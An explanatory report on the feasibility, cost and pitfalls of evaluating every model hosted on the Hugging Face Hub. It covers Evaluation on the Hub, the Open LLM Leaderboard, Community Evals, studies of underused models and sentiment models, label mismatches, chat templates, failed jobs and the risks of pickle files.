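# Evaluating every model on a shared hub: feasibility, cost and risks

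## What a model hub is, and three attempts to evaluate what it hosts

A model hub is a public website where anyone can upload and download trained machine-learning models and the datasets used to train and test them. Hub-wide evaluation means automatically testing thousands or more of those models with one standard procedure. Since the site hosts both the models and the tests, a program could in principle evaluate every model. Hugging Face, which runs the largest hub, has made three attempts at some part of this since 2022.

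Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in September 2026, for $12.93 billion according to Euronews (2026). In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), said the company's site, known as the Hub, hosts more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. Researchers' counts from earlier in the year are consistent with his figure for models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports more than 2.6 million public models on 28 February, and *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) reports 2,942,466 in a later snapshot. However, *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) reports over 800,000 datasets, so Huang's figure for those may be out of date. The Hub has grown quickly. Of the models in the later snapshot, 100,576 date from 2022 and 1,145,805 from 2025, or more than 3,100 new models a day in 2025.

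### What a hub stores

Every model on the Hub has its own repository, a folder with a version history. The repository mainly holds the model's weights, the numbers (often billions) that are set during training and determine what the model does. A small configuration file describes the network's structure so that software can load the weights correctly. The uploader describes the model on a page called the model card, often including self-reported test scores. Datasets have the same kind of repository. The repositories use Git, the version-control system programmers use for code, so anyone can see who changed a file and when, or download a model as it stood on a given date.

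A few formats dominate among uploaded models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* lists four: transformers, a software library for loading and running models; safetensors, a file format for weights; peft, a library for training small add-ons to an existing model; and diffusers, a library for image generators. This is why automatic testing looks feasible, since a program that can load one transformers model should be able to load a hundred thousand others. Without anyone having to ask the uploader for files, the program reads the configuration file, builds the network, loads the weights, fetches a dataset, feeds in the questions one by one and compares the output with the answer key.

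Suppose a company uploads a general language model called Heron. A hospital trains Heron further on medical notes and uploads the result, Heron-Med, which is called a fine-tune. A student uploads another fine-tune, Heron-Maths, made by training Heron on school mathematics. A hobbyist then averages the weights of Heron-Med and Heron-Maths, number by number, and uploads the result as Heron-Blend, which is called a merge and took no training. Heron and its three descendants form one model tree.

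Suppose a researcher tests all four models on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. This one has 1,000 exam questions with four options each. An evaluation harness, the software that asks the questions and marks the answers, puts every question to each model in the same wording. Heron gets 61% right, Heron-Med 58%, Heron-Maths 64% and Heron-Blend 66%. A public page that ranks these scores from the top is a leaderboard. Heron-Blend leads it but may not be the best model to use. Hugging Face cautions in its *Leaderboards documentation* that merges tend to score above their actual performance.

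### Evaluation on the Hub, 2022

Before the Hub had central testing, EvalAI (2019) and Dynaboard (2021) offered forms of evaluation as a service, in which a model's maker submits it and another party runs the tests. On a hub, makers have already submitted their models by uploading them.

In June 2022 Hugging Face launched Evaluation on the Hub, a free service in which a user picked a dataset, a metric and some models from menus, and Hugging Face's machines ran the test. A Weights & Biases notice from 28 June, *Hugging Face Announces Evaluation On The Hub*, recommended it to people who wanted to see how a model did on a dataset without setting up code. *Evaluate & Evaluation on the Hub* (von Werra, Tunstall and colleagues, 2022), the paper describing the system, presented it as a remedy for unreliable self-reported scores. It pointed out that small and often undocumented choices, such as the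 random seed, can change a model's result, which makes many self-reported comparisons unreliable. It also cited a replication study of 255 machine-learning papers in which only 63% of the results held up.

The paper's abstract promises evaluation of "over 75,000 models and 11,000 datasets", free and at the click of a button. It is easy to read this as a report of work done. The two numbers are the size of the menus. Multiplied together they give 825 million pairs of model and dataset, and most of those pairs are meaningless: a speech recogniser can do nothing with a written film review, and a translator from French has no business with a folder of X-rays. (With Huang's figures for 2026 the same multiplication gives 1.5 trillion.)

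The range of tasks was narrow too. The Evaluator, the tool in the accompanying software library that ran a model on a dataset, supported four tasks at the time: classifying texts, labelling individual words in a text, classifying images, and answering questions. The online service's code lists ten, including translation and summarisation. Neither list includes open-ended text generation, now one of the largest task groups on the Hub. Hugging Face later archived the service and now refers visitors who want to evaluate language models to a collection of leaderboards.

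### The Open LLM Leaderboard, 2023 to 2025

The second attempt covered only language models. A team at Hugging Face working on RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers) wanted to compare several published models but could not reproduce their scores. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, some scores came without code, and others came from prompts chosen to show the model at its best. The team ran the models itself, with the same questions in the same order, and published the results on a leaderboard. Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201* dates the leaderboard's launch to summer 2023 and describes it as quickly becoming the standard reference for open models. The leaderboard drew 2 million visitors within a year.

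Anyone could submit a model that a stable version of the transformers library supported. Hugging Face reran every test on its own research cluster, in spare hours, with one frozen version of the research group EleutherAI's test harness. It excluded closed models, which outsiders can reach only through a company's interface. Hugging Face's *FAQ* says this is because their owners can change them without notice and nobody else can run them in a uniform environment.

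The Open LLM Leaderboard tested about 11,000 models, according to Hugging Face. The company's evaluation team gives "over 11K models evaluated since 2023" on its *OpenEvals* page, and Clémentine Fourrier, who leads the team, also gives 11,000, over two years. The "13k" beside the leaderboard's name on that page is a count of likes. The surviving results tables support the 11,000 figure. The first version's table, in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*, has about 7,260 rows, and Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, counts 4,576 models in the second version, for a total of roughly 11,800. The number of distinct models must be somewhat lower, because some went through both versions and others appear twice at different numerical precisions.

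The leaderboard is by far the largest central testing effort on the Hub's models. About 1.16 million of the models in the 2026 snapshot date from before 2025, so the leaderboard covered around 1% of what the Hub then held. It averaged about 15 models a day, and uploaders in 2025 added 200 times as many a day.

In June 2024 Hugging Face threw out the leaderboard's tests and started again with harder ones. It gave three reasons:

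- Models had become too good. On HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, three of the original benchmarks, they were reaching the human baseline, so the scores no longer separated them.
- Some newer models showed signs of contamination, meaning that test questions or close copies of them had got into the training data. GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) were the worst affected, since some popular fine-tuning datasets included them.
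- The tests had mistakes in them. MMLU had wrong answers in its key. On GSM8K the harness treated a colon as the end of an answer, which cut off models that liked to explain themselves. Several models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, had scored zero for this reason and did decently on the harder mathematics test that came next.

The six replacements still turn up all over the literature on open models.

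| Benchmark | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer knowledge questions with ten options instead of MMLU's four |
| GPQA | Answer doctoral-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that laypeople find very hard |
| MuSR | Solve puzzles of about 1,000 words, such as murder mysteries |
| MATH, level 5 | Solve the hardest problems from a set of high-school competitions |
| IFEval | Obey checkable instructions, such as including a certain keyword |
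| BBH | Handle 23 mixed tasks, from logical expressions to sarcasm |

Hugging Face also changed the arithmetic. The old ranking averaged raw scores, which rewards guessing, because a model that picks at random gets 50 out of 100 on a two-option test and close to zero on a test where it must write out the answer. The new one first rescaled each score so that chance counts as 0 and perfection as 100:

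$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{raw score} - \text{chance}}{100 - \text{chance}}$$

Suppose two models take two tests, one with written answers and one with two options per question. Model A scores 0 on the written test and 52 on the two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. But guessing scores about 50 on the two-option test. If that test is rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100, A's 52 becomes 4, and B's 40 counts as 0 because it is below chance. B, the only model that scored clearly above chance on either test, now has the higher average, 5 to 2.

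The new tests and score calculations moved some models by as many as 59 places, according to the news report *Challenging Human-Level Models*. The new leader, Qwen2-72B-Instruct from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 43.02, and Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct came second with 36.67. The old ranking therefore partly reflected how well models suited the old questions, though the corrected errors also account for some of the movement.

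Hugging Face had also noticed that many of the roughly 7,500 models it had tested by then had few users. Some of the highest-ranked models had gone through more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning and merging. The company responded by giving priority to models from a hand-picked list of makers and to models that users voted for.

The second version closed to submissions on 13 March 2025, after about nine months. Kearns reports that its creators considered it obsolete because its six benchmarks did not test reasoning or agentic abilities (working through a task in many steps with tools). The next day, burtenshaw gave a more positive view of the retirement in a post on the Hub, saying that the community now had a range of specialised leaderboards for chatbots, vision models and agents, and that it was more sustainable to "share the load" than to rely on one company to evaluate every language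 model.

One developer replied angrily that the replacements held only the big providers' models and that people who trained their own now had nowhere to compare them. The complaint is self-interested, since the developer says their own model had been the top one of its kind, but the sizes of the replacement leaderboards give it some support. Hugging Face's guide *Evaluate on the Hub* lists a vision leaderboard with about 272 models and a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search, with a little over 100. Both are useful but far shorter than the one that closed. The same developer suggested moving the largest models to a separate, paid leaderboard because they use the most resources.

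### Community Evals, since February 2026

Hugging Face's third attempt leaves most of the computing to others. *Community Evals*, published on 4 February 2026, reported that papers, model cards and evaluation platforms gave different scores for the same model, with no single place to check which was right. The owner of a benchmark dataset can now register it with a file that fixes how to run the test, and the Hub then builds a leaderboard from results stored in the models' own repositories, whether the model's maker or somebody else supplied them. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* notes that using Git for this also leaves a lasting record of who added or altered a score.

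Community Evals deliberately uses a small set of tests. It started with a shortlist of four benchmarks, whereas the 2022 service offered 11,000 datasets. The shortlist included MMLU-Pro and GPQA, both carried over from the retired leaderboard, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions). Hugging Face has since added others, including SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs faults in real software. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* explains that each entry gives a score, its source and a mark showing whether anyone has independently verified it.

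Hugging Face said at the launch that the system would not fix saturated benchmarks or stop people from training on test questions. It would only show who had tested what, and how. In August 2026 its documentation, *Evaluation Results*, still marked the feature as a work in progress. Collecting scores is much cheaper for the company than producing them, but somebody has to run the model first, and an obscure fine-tune like Heron-Med will have no score unless its maker or a volunteer pays for the test.

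## What testing thousands of models reveals that downloads and model cards do not

People who choose a model on the Hub mostly go by its download count and its model card. If these already lead them to the best models, there is little reason to test the others. In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) tested more than 2,000 models to compare two hypotheses. Under "efficient discovery", a few models get nearly all the downloads because users have worked out which ones are best. Under "information asymmetry", better models go unnoticed because nobody can test millions of models, so users settle for a well-known release. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by members of the same group, leaned towards the second view. It described most public models as "effectively lost" because,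 without documentation, nobody can reliably tell what they do or where they came from.

Downloads are concentrated in a small share of models. Kahana and colleagues write that 0.0015% of models account for 95% of all downloads, which would be about 30 models out of two million. The project page for *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* gives the share as just under 0.15%, or up to 3,000 models. The project page is probably right, because 0.0015 equals 0.15% and somebody may have put a percent sign after the fraction without converting it. On either figure, most models get little use, and more than 90% get 15 downloads a month or fewer.

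### The search for hidden gems

The study covers four model trees, which descend from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Mistral 7B, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, where "B" means billions of weights. Kahana and colleagues compared models only within a tree, where all models need about the same computing power to run, so that a better score could not simply come from a bigger model. From each tree they took up to 400 fine-tunes and up to 400 adapters, which are small add-ons trained on top of an unchanged base model. Each group included the 300 most downloaded and 100 picked at random from the rest. Many failed to download or run, which left 2,026.

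Each model then answered 2,500 questions sampled at random from *RouterBench* (2024), a collection of existing benchmarks, with about 500 from each of five tests. Four of the five were also on the first Open LLM Leaderboard: MMLU (knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC (school science) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). The fifth was MBPP (writing short Python programs).

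A "hidden gem" is a model that meets three conditions on a given test. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the 1% of models in the tree with the most downloads, $\mathcal{E}$ the 1% with the highest scores, and $r_i$ the score of model $m_i$. Then $m_i$ is a gem if

$$m_i \notin \mathcal{P}, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{E}, \qquad r_i > \max_{m_j \in \mathcal{P}} r_j .$$

A model qualifies if it is outside the popular group, is among the top scorers, and beats every popular model. The last condition is the hardest to meet. The first is easy, since a model just outside the top 1% by downloads counts as unpopular.

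Kahana and colleagues found gems in all four trees and on all five tests. Each cell in the table gives the score of the best popular model, followed by the gem's score. The gem is often a different model from one column to the next.

| Model tree | ARC | WinoGrande | MMLU | MBPP | GSM8K | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 79.3 → 84.1 | 66.0 → 67.1 | 65.5 → 67.8 | 68.6 → 73.3 | 83.5 → 89.0 | 71.6 → 73.2 |
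| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.0 → 91.1 | 67.1 → 72.5 | 71.3 → 73.9 | 80.9 → 82.1 | 89.7 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 79.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 → 81.8 | 56.4 → 66.9 | 56.6 → 66.2 | 47.0 → 58.8 | 40.6 → 80.7 | 55.6 → 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 → 86.0 | 59.7 → 67.1 | 64.1 → 71.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 | 83.2 → 96.0 | 71.3 → 74.7 |

The gains range from 0.8 points for Qwen 7B across all five tests to 40.1 points for Mistral in mathematics. The paper's main example is a Llama fine-tune that raises the mathematics score from 83.2% to 96.0% at no extra running cost.

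How much a user gains from the search depends on whether they are tied to one tree. The Mistral gem's 80.7% in mathematics is a huge improvement on 40.6%, but the popular Qwen 3B model gets 83.5% with less than half the weights, so anyone using Mistral for mathematics would have gained more by switching to Qwen 3B than by searching the Mistral tree. Someone free to choose among all four trees would probably start with the popular Qwen 7B model, whose overall 78.3% beats the best generalist the search found in any of the other three. For that person, testing 2,026 models adds 0.8 points overall, between 1 and 3 points in science, knowledge and coding, 5.4 on pronouns and 6.3 in mathematics. Some users have a reason to stay with one tree, such as a licence or software built around one model. But all four base models date from 2023 or 2024, and a newer release may by now beat both the popular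 model and the gem.

Popularity is also a better guide to model quality than the paper's framing suggests. The best popular model ranked about 30th of 650 in the Qwen 7B tree, 41st of 617 in the Llama tree, 57th of 479 in the Qwen 3B tree and 62nd of 280 in the Mistral tree. A model picked at random scored 11 to 18 points lower than the popular one. Kahana and colleagues conclude that their findings refute efficient discovery, and they are probably right if the hypothesis is that users have found the very best model for every task. But choosing by downloads works well for avoiding bad models.

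### Luck, answer format and leaked questions

A gem is the top scorer among hundreds of models, so its score usually owes something to luck. Kahana and colleagues also ran every model both with and without its system prompt (the standing instructions that come with it) and kept the better result for each test, which adds another chance for a lucky score. The 0.8-point gain in the Qwen 7B tree is 20 questions out of 2,500, about as large as the ordinary sampling error on a test of that length. Roughly 29 models scored within that 20-question gap. Many fine-tunes that hardly differ from their parent would produce much the same pattern. The overall gains for Llama (3.4 points, or 85 questions) and Mistral (14 points, or 350) are too large for luck alone to explain.

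Part of the gap could come from the format of the answers. The researchers cut off multiple-choice answers after 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), because such questions normally need only one. A popular chat model that explains its reasoning before choosing may reach the limit before it gives an answer, while a fine-tune that answers with a single letter does not. Some gems may be no more capable than their parent models and score higher only because they answer in the expected format.

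A more serious problem with the Llama result in mathematics is that the model had probably seen the questions. In an appendix, Kahana and colleagues describe this gem as Nvidia's official fine-tune of Llama for mathematics, which is most likely *OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B*. That model's card lists 91.7% on GSM8K, against 84.5% for the official Llama. Kahana and colleagues measured 96.0% for the gem and 83.2% for the popular Llama. Easier questions alone would not explain the gem's higher score, because the popular Llama did slightly worse on them while the fine-tune did 4.3 points better. Even when Nvidia had its model answer each question 256 times and took the most common answer, it scored only 94.1%.

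One possible explanation is that Nvidia's model was trained on many of the GSM8K questions in the RouterBench collection. GSM8K has about 7,470 training questions and 1,320 test questions, according to *DCR* (2025), a paper on measuring contamination. *LLMRank* (Agrawal and Gupta, 2025) reports 7,450 GSM8K questions in RouterBench, so even if every test question is included, more than 6,100 must come from the training part. According to *OpenMathInstruct-2* (Toshniwal, Du and colleagues, 2025), the training data for Nvidia's model was built by having a much larger Llama model write solutions to the training questions of GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark, and generate similar new questions.

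Nvidia's team did nothing wrong by using these questions, which were meant for training, and it removed invented questions that overlapped with the official test sets. But Kahana and colleagues then drew their test largely from questions the model had been trained on. A leak is therefore likely, but it may not account for the whole 4.3 points, because the two teams may also have prompted the models differently. Nvidia's own comparison, which shows a gain of 7.2 points instead of 12.8, is probably the better estimate of what a user would get.

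The rest of the mathematics column needs the same caution, because GSM8K's training questions are routinely used to fine-tune models for mathematics. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that training Llama 2 on reworded GSM8K test questions raised its score from 28.7 to 95.3. Popular models may also have had some exposure. *DCR* puts the contamination risk of Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K at 36.1% before any further training, so the bias in the Qwen trees could go in either direction.

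The paper's description of its methods and its list of limitations mention neither a check for leaked questions nor a second test of the gems on new ones. A second test would take little work, because there are only 24 gems, one for each cell of the table. Running them and their popular rivals on newly written questions would address both lucky scores and leaked questions.

### Why users missed them

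Kahana and colleagues also looked at whether anyone could have found the gems by reading their model cards. Nineteen of the 24 cards had no performance results. Another three listed results only for South-East Asian languages, which were unrelated to what made the models gems. Of the remaining two models, one is a Qwen 3B fine-tune whose card reports scores for the programming language Fortran, although the model turned out to be the best in its tree at Python. The other is Nvidia's mathematics model.

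For the other 22 models, this is good evidence that model cards fail. It is also the study's best argument for central testing, because users could learn about these models only by running them.

Nvidia's model does not fit the information-asymmetry hypothesis well. Nvidia had published the model's score on the benchmark that Kahana and colleagues used, next to the official Llama's lower score, yet a saved copy of the model card shows only 83 downloads in a month. The card also warns that the model may not give good answers outside mathematics. Most people who download an 8-billion-weight Llama presumably want a general assistant, so they have good reason to pass over a specialist, however well it does on school problems. A low download count can therefore mean that informed users want something else, not only that users lack information.

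### Five hundred sentiment models

In an earlier study, *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about sentiment models, a simpler kind of model that sorts texts into positive, negative and neutral. They found 1,207 of these models on the Hub in August 2024 and tested the 500 most downloaded on tweets, Amazon reviews and sentences about finance. They divided the texts into easy, ambiguous and hard according to how confidently and steadily another model learned to label them.

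They then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the order of the models by downloads with their order by score. The correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Downloads and scores correlated at 0.20 to 0.27 on most groups of texts, but at only 0.09 on the hard tweets, which is too low to distinguish from chance. Likes were a slightly worse guide than downloads. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on the training part of each dataset, the correlation with downloads fell to between −0.07 and −0.15 on the easy and ambiguous texts, though it stayed positive on the hard ones. Someone who plans to fine-tune a sentiment model can therefore mostly ignore the download count.

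These correlations probably understate how useful downloads are. The paper's main example of a popular model that performs badly is german-sentiment-bert, which ranked 12th by downloads and 266th by score on the easy tweets, but it is a German model and the tweets are in English. Judging by their names, 8 of the 20 most downloaded models in the sample serve a single language other than English, including Hebrew, Japanese, Korean and Russian. People download these models to use in those languages, so a fair test of popularity would rank the models for each language separately on texts in that language, and the correlation might well be higher.

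Four annotators each checked all 500 model cards for 39 items, making 78,000 judgements. About 80% of the models had no details about how they were trained, 74% had nothing about evaluation, and 96% did not mention biases, risks or limitations. For 23%, the meaning of the output was unclear, because the model returns a label such as "Label 0" and nobody has documented whether that is positive or negative. Models with fuller cards got more downloads (a correlation of 0.62) but scored only slightly better (0.15 to 0.23), so a good card seems to attract users but indicate little about quality.

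The study's best-known figure, that about 88% of authors overstate their models' performance, rests on much weaker evidence than the wording suggests. About 60% of the models had no reported score, so the figure can cover at most about 200 models. Hardly any card named the dataset behind its score, so Kadasi and colleagues could not repeat the authors' tests. Instead, they ran the models on their own three datasets and counted how many scored below the result on their card.

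A lower score on a different test does not show that the first score was false. The maker of Heron-Med, the medical fine-tune from the earlier example, could honestly report 85% on questions about hospital notes even though the model gets 58% on the general exam. Showing that authors overstate their results would require running each model on the dataset its author used and getting a lower score. Kadasi and colleagues did show that a sentiment model's reported score poorly predicts how it will do on somebody else's texts.

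They then tested this on texts that no model could have trained on, 1,000 Reddit comments, mostly about politics in South Asia and its neighbours, which four students labelled. The models' average reported score was 0.74 on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many cases a model catches with how often the cases it flags are correct. On the Reddit comments, the average was 0.41. Some of this drop comes from the comments themselves. The students' agreement with each other was only 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so even an excellent model could not have matched their labels closely. The drop is still large, and someone relying on the model cards would not have expected it.

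### What researchers do with scores on many models

Scores on many models are also useful to people who don't plan to download any of them. For research on models in general, it matters less if one score is a few points too high.

One use of such results is forecasting performance. A laboratory normally has to train a series of models of different sizes to learn how ability grows with the computing power used in training, and few can afford this. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used about 100 models that others had already trained and published. They found that a few underlying abilities explain most of the differences in benchmark scores, and that model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn computing power into those abilities. They could then use results on simple tests to predict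 how well models such as GPT-4 would do on agent tasks, which are much more expensive to run. Kearns has since used a far larger set, the models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, to study whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are supposed to.

Testing many models also shows whether they make the same mistakes. This matters, for example, to a company that uses one model to check another, or to a job applicant who hopes a different employer's software will judge them differently, since both are relying on the two models to make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a test with four options, two models guessing at random among the three wrong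 ones would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models shared many errors even when they came from different companies.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They also found that a model acting as a judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it. This matters for evaluation because many newer benchmarks use a language model to grade answers.

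On a hub, shared descent complicates this kind of research. Thousands of fine-tunes and merges descend from a handful of base models and inherit their errors, so a study of several thousand hosted models has far fewer independent cases than models. Researchers need to know which base models each model descends from. To study shared errors, they also need every model's answer to every question, because two models that both score 61% may have failed on the same questions or quite different ones. An entry in Community Evals records the score and its source, so a study like Kim's would depend on whether the people who ran each test also published the answers.

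## Getting a stranger's model to run on a public dataset, safely

A researcher testing one model can work out by hand how to load it, what input it expects and what its outputs mean. A hub-wide evaluation has to automate this for models and datasets whose makers mostly didn't design them to work together. It also has to load files from strangers, and some of those files can run their own code.

### One job on the 2022 service

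Suppose a user of Evaluation on the Hub wanted to test a sentiment model on a dataset of 1,000 tweets. According to Hugging Face's code for the service's web page, they had to pick the dataset, then one of the ten supported tasks (here, sorting texts into more than two classes), then the part of the dataset to use. A note on the page advised caution about using the training part.

Next they had to match the columns. Uploaders name columns as they like, so one dataset has "text" and "label" where another has "tweet" and "sentiment". The service used fixed names, and the user had to specify which column held the text and which held the correct answer. Question answering needed four columns: the passage, the question, the answer's text and its position in the passage. A dataset's owner could save these choices in its card so that later users could start a job with one click. Few owners had done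 so at the launch, when Weights & Biases told readers to expect to configure most datasets themselves. According to Evalap's *Publish a Dataset*, users of a French government platform must still rename their columns or supply a mapping.

The last menu let users choose up to ten models per job. It listed far fewer than the advertised 75,000 models, because for most tasks it included only those whose cards named both the chosen task and the chosen dataset. This probably excluded many models. Of the 500 sentiment models that Kadasi and colleagues later examined, nearly 68% had no information about their training data.

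Once the user submitted the form, the service dropped any model it had already tested in the same way and queued the rest. The jobs ran on AutoTrain, Hugging Face's system for training models automatically. Each job got one machine, 200 GB of disk space and up to 48 hours, though according to the page, results would be ready within about an hour. As von Werra and colleagues describe it, the job downloaded the dataset and the models, ran them, computed the scores and saved every individual prediction as a new dataset on the Hub. It then opened a pull request, a public proposal to add the score to the model's card, which the model's owner could accept or close.

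### When the labels do not match

Even when the columns are matched correctly, the score can be wrong because the model's labels don't match the dataset's. Many sentiment models return undocumented codes such as Label_0, and the dataset has its own codes for negative, neutral and positive. The web page had menus for matching columns but none for matching labels.

Suppose the maker of the sentiment model trained it so that Label_0 means negative, Label_1 neutral and Label_2 positive, but never wrote this down. On the 1,000 tweets, it gives these answers:

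| Tweets | Label_0 | Label_1 | Label_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 negative | 170 | 25 | 5 |
| 600 neutral | 30 | 540 | 30 |
| 200 positive | 5 | 25 | 170 |

With the correct mapping, the model gets 170 + 540 + 170 = 880 tweets right, or 88%. If the program assumes the opposite order, with positive first, the 540 neutral answers still count because neutral is in the middle either way. But the program marks nearly all the negative and positive tweets wrong, giving credit only for the 10 where the model had mistaken negative for positive or the reverse, so the score falls to 55%.

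A score of 55% doesn't look like a mistake, because guessing would give 33% and a mediocre model could easily score in the fifties. If the program had read Label_0 as neutral, Label_1 as positive and Label_2 as negative, the score would have been 6%, and somebody would probably have investigated.

One safeguard is to try all six possible label orders on a sample of tweets and keep the one that scores highest. This works for a good model, because the correct order scores much higher than the others, but if a model is close to guessing, which order scores highest is mostly luck. Giskard offers another automatic evaluator for models on the Hub. It warns the user if the labels do not match, and the user has to pair them up by meaning.

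Kadasi and colleagues ran into the same problem when choosing models to test. The Hub has a category for text classification, but they needed sentiment models with exactly three classes, so they ran a sample text through the models in that category and counted the classes returned. They accepted three-class models with "sentiment" in the name and checked the output labels of the others by hand for words such as "positive" and variants such as "neg", "negativ" and "notr". This gave them 1,207 models. The true number is probably higher, since the method misses any model whose name and labels don't show that it classifies sentiment. A few of the low scores may also come from mapping labels to the wrong classes, since many of the models had unclear labels.

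### Prompts, chat formats and the eval.yaml file

Hugging Face extended the service to language models in October 2022. Hugging Face's *Very Large Language Models and How to Evaluate Them* (2022) explains the method, which avoids coded labels altogether. The dataset supplies a prompt and several possible completions. For the tweets, the prompt could be the tweet followed by "The mood of this tweet is", and the completions "negative", "neutral" and "positive". The software attaches each completion $c$ to the prompt and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the completion's tokens:

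$$s(c) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(c_t \mid \text{prompt}, c_1, \dots, c_{t-1})$$

It then normalises the totals and takes the completion with the highest result as the model's answer. If "positive", "neutral" and "negative" are each a single token, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02, their totals are −1.6, −3.0 and −3.9, and the answer is "positive". This method also removed the need for a card that named the dataset. Any language model with up to 66 billion weights could be tested, although one of that size could take 35 minutes just to load.

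Comparing probabilities does not work when the model has to write out a solution, as many newer tests require. Prompt format also matters for chat models, which developers train on conversations with special markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. A template stored with the model defines these markers, and a harness that omits them gives the model text in a format it was not trained on. Red Hat's *Partner Model Validation Guide* (2025) lists a separate setting for applying the template and notes that most templates already insert the start-of-text marker, so a harness that adds its own will duplicate it. The Open LLM Leaderboard let submitters choose whether to use a template.

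The harness must then extract the answer from the model's output. This step failed for several 01.AI models, which scored zero on GSM8K because of the colon. Hugging Face could spot that failure because a zero stands out, but a rule that misses one correct answer in ten would be much harder to notice.

Under Community Evals, the benchmark's owner makes most of these decisions in the registration file, eval.yaml. The Hub checks the file's format on upload. For now, Hugging Face also has to add each benchmark to an approved list. Hugging Face's documentation gives the file for Humanity's Last Exam as an example:

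| Part of the file | Setting for Humanity's Last Exam | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| evaluation_framework | inspect-ai | Names the software that runs the test |
| split | test | Selects the part of the dataset to use |
| field_spec | The question, image and answer columns | Matches columns to the model's input and the answer key |
| solvers | A standing instruction, then one generated reply | Sets how the model gets from question to answer |
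| scorers | Grading by OpenAI's o3-mini | Sets how to mark the reply |

The field_spec entry serves the same purpose as the column menus from 2022, but the owner now sets it once for everybody. Under the standing instruction, the model must give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, in a fixed layout. A second language model, o3-mini, then judges whether the answer agrees with the key. This method can accept correct answers that a search for an exact string would miss, but every score now depends on the judgement of a closed model that OpenAI could withdraw.

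The file specifies most of the benchmark's setup, but its documented fields do not include the model's chat template or the numerical precision at which to load it, so two people who follow the same file can still run the same model differently. Unless the owner changes the default, the leaderboard also initially shows only base models. It would show Heron, from the earlier example, but not Heron-Med, Heron-Maths or Heron-Blend.

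### Why jobs fail

The Open LLM Leaderboard kept a public request file for every submission, which recorded who had submitted the model and how far the job had got. Hugging Face's FAQ attributes failures mostly to corrupted files and configuration errors, and occasionally to the company's own hardware or connections. Exchanges on the leaderboard's forum give some examples:

- The leaderboard's software could not read the weights of a model from MaziyarPanahi, in *My submission has failed*, and so reserved too little memory for it. The model worked on its maker's own machine. Staff advised converting it to safetensors, and the maker replied that they had not noticed it was in another format.
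- A user in *Model Failure* had followed the instructions, but every model they submitted failed. Staff explained that the company's cluster automatically cancelled leaderboard jobs when more urgent work needed the machines, and restarted them later.
- Most of the recent submissions from chargoddard, in *Multiple model failures*, ran for two to five hours and then showed up as failed, although the user had checked that they all loaded. The model they gave as an example had in fact passed. A connection and login fault over a weekend had stopped the results from uploading, and staff had to add them by hand.

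Submitters can easily prevent some failures by first loading the model with the standard software and making sure that it is public, as instructed in *Demo leaderboard*, a copy of the Hub's template for new leaderboards. But the models did not cause the interrupted jobs and lost results, and the request files still recorded some of these incidents as failures, so a missing score is poor evidence that a model is broken.

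These cases don't show how often jobs fail. Kadasi and colleagues excluded about 4% of their sentiment models from one analysis because of errors. The hidden-gems study, which used much larger models, lost at most 37% of those it selected.

### Files that can run programs

Pickle is the Python programming language's built-in way of saving objects, and PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, adopted it for saving weights. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and a computer loads the file by carrying them out. These instructions can call almost any function available to Python. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a model file with an added command that deletes everything on the developer's machine as soon as the file is loaded, before the model is run.

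Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file holds the weights and little else, so loading it means copying numbers into memory. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent security audits support the format's reputation for safety.

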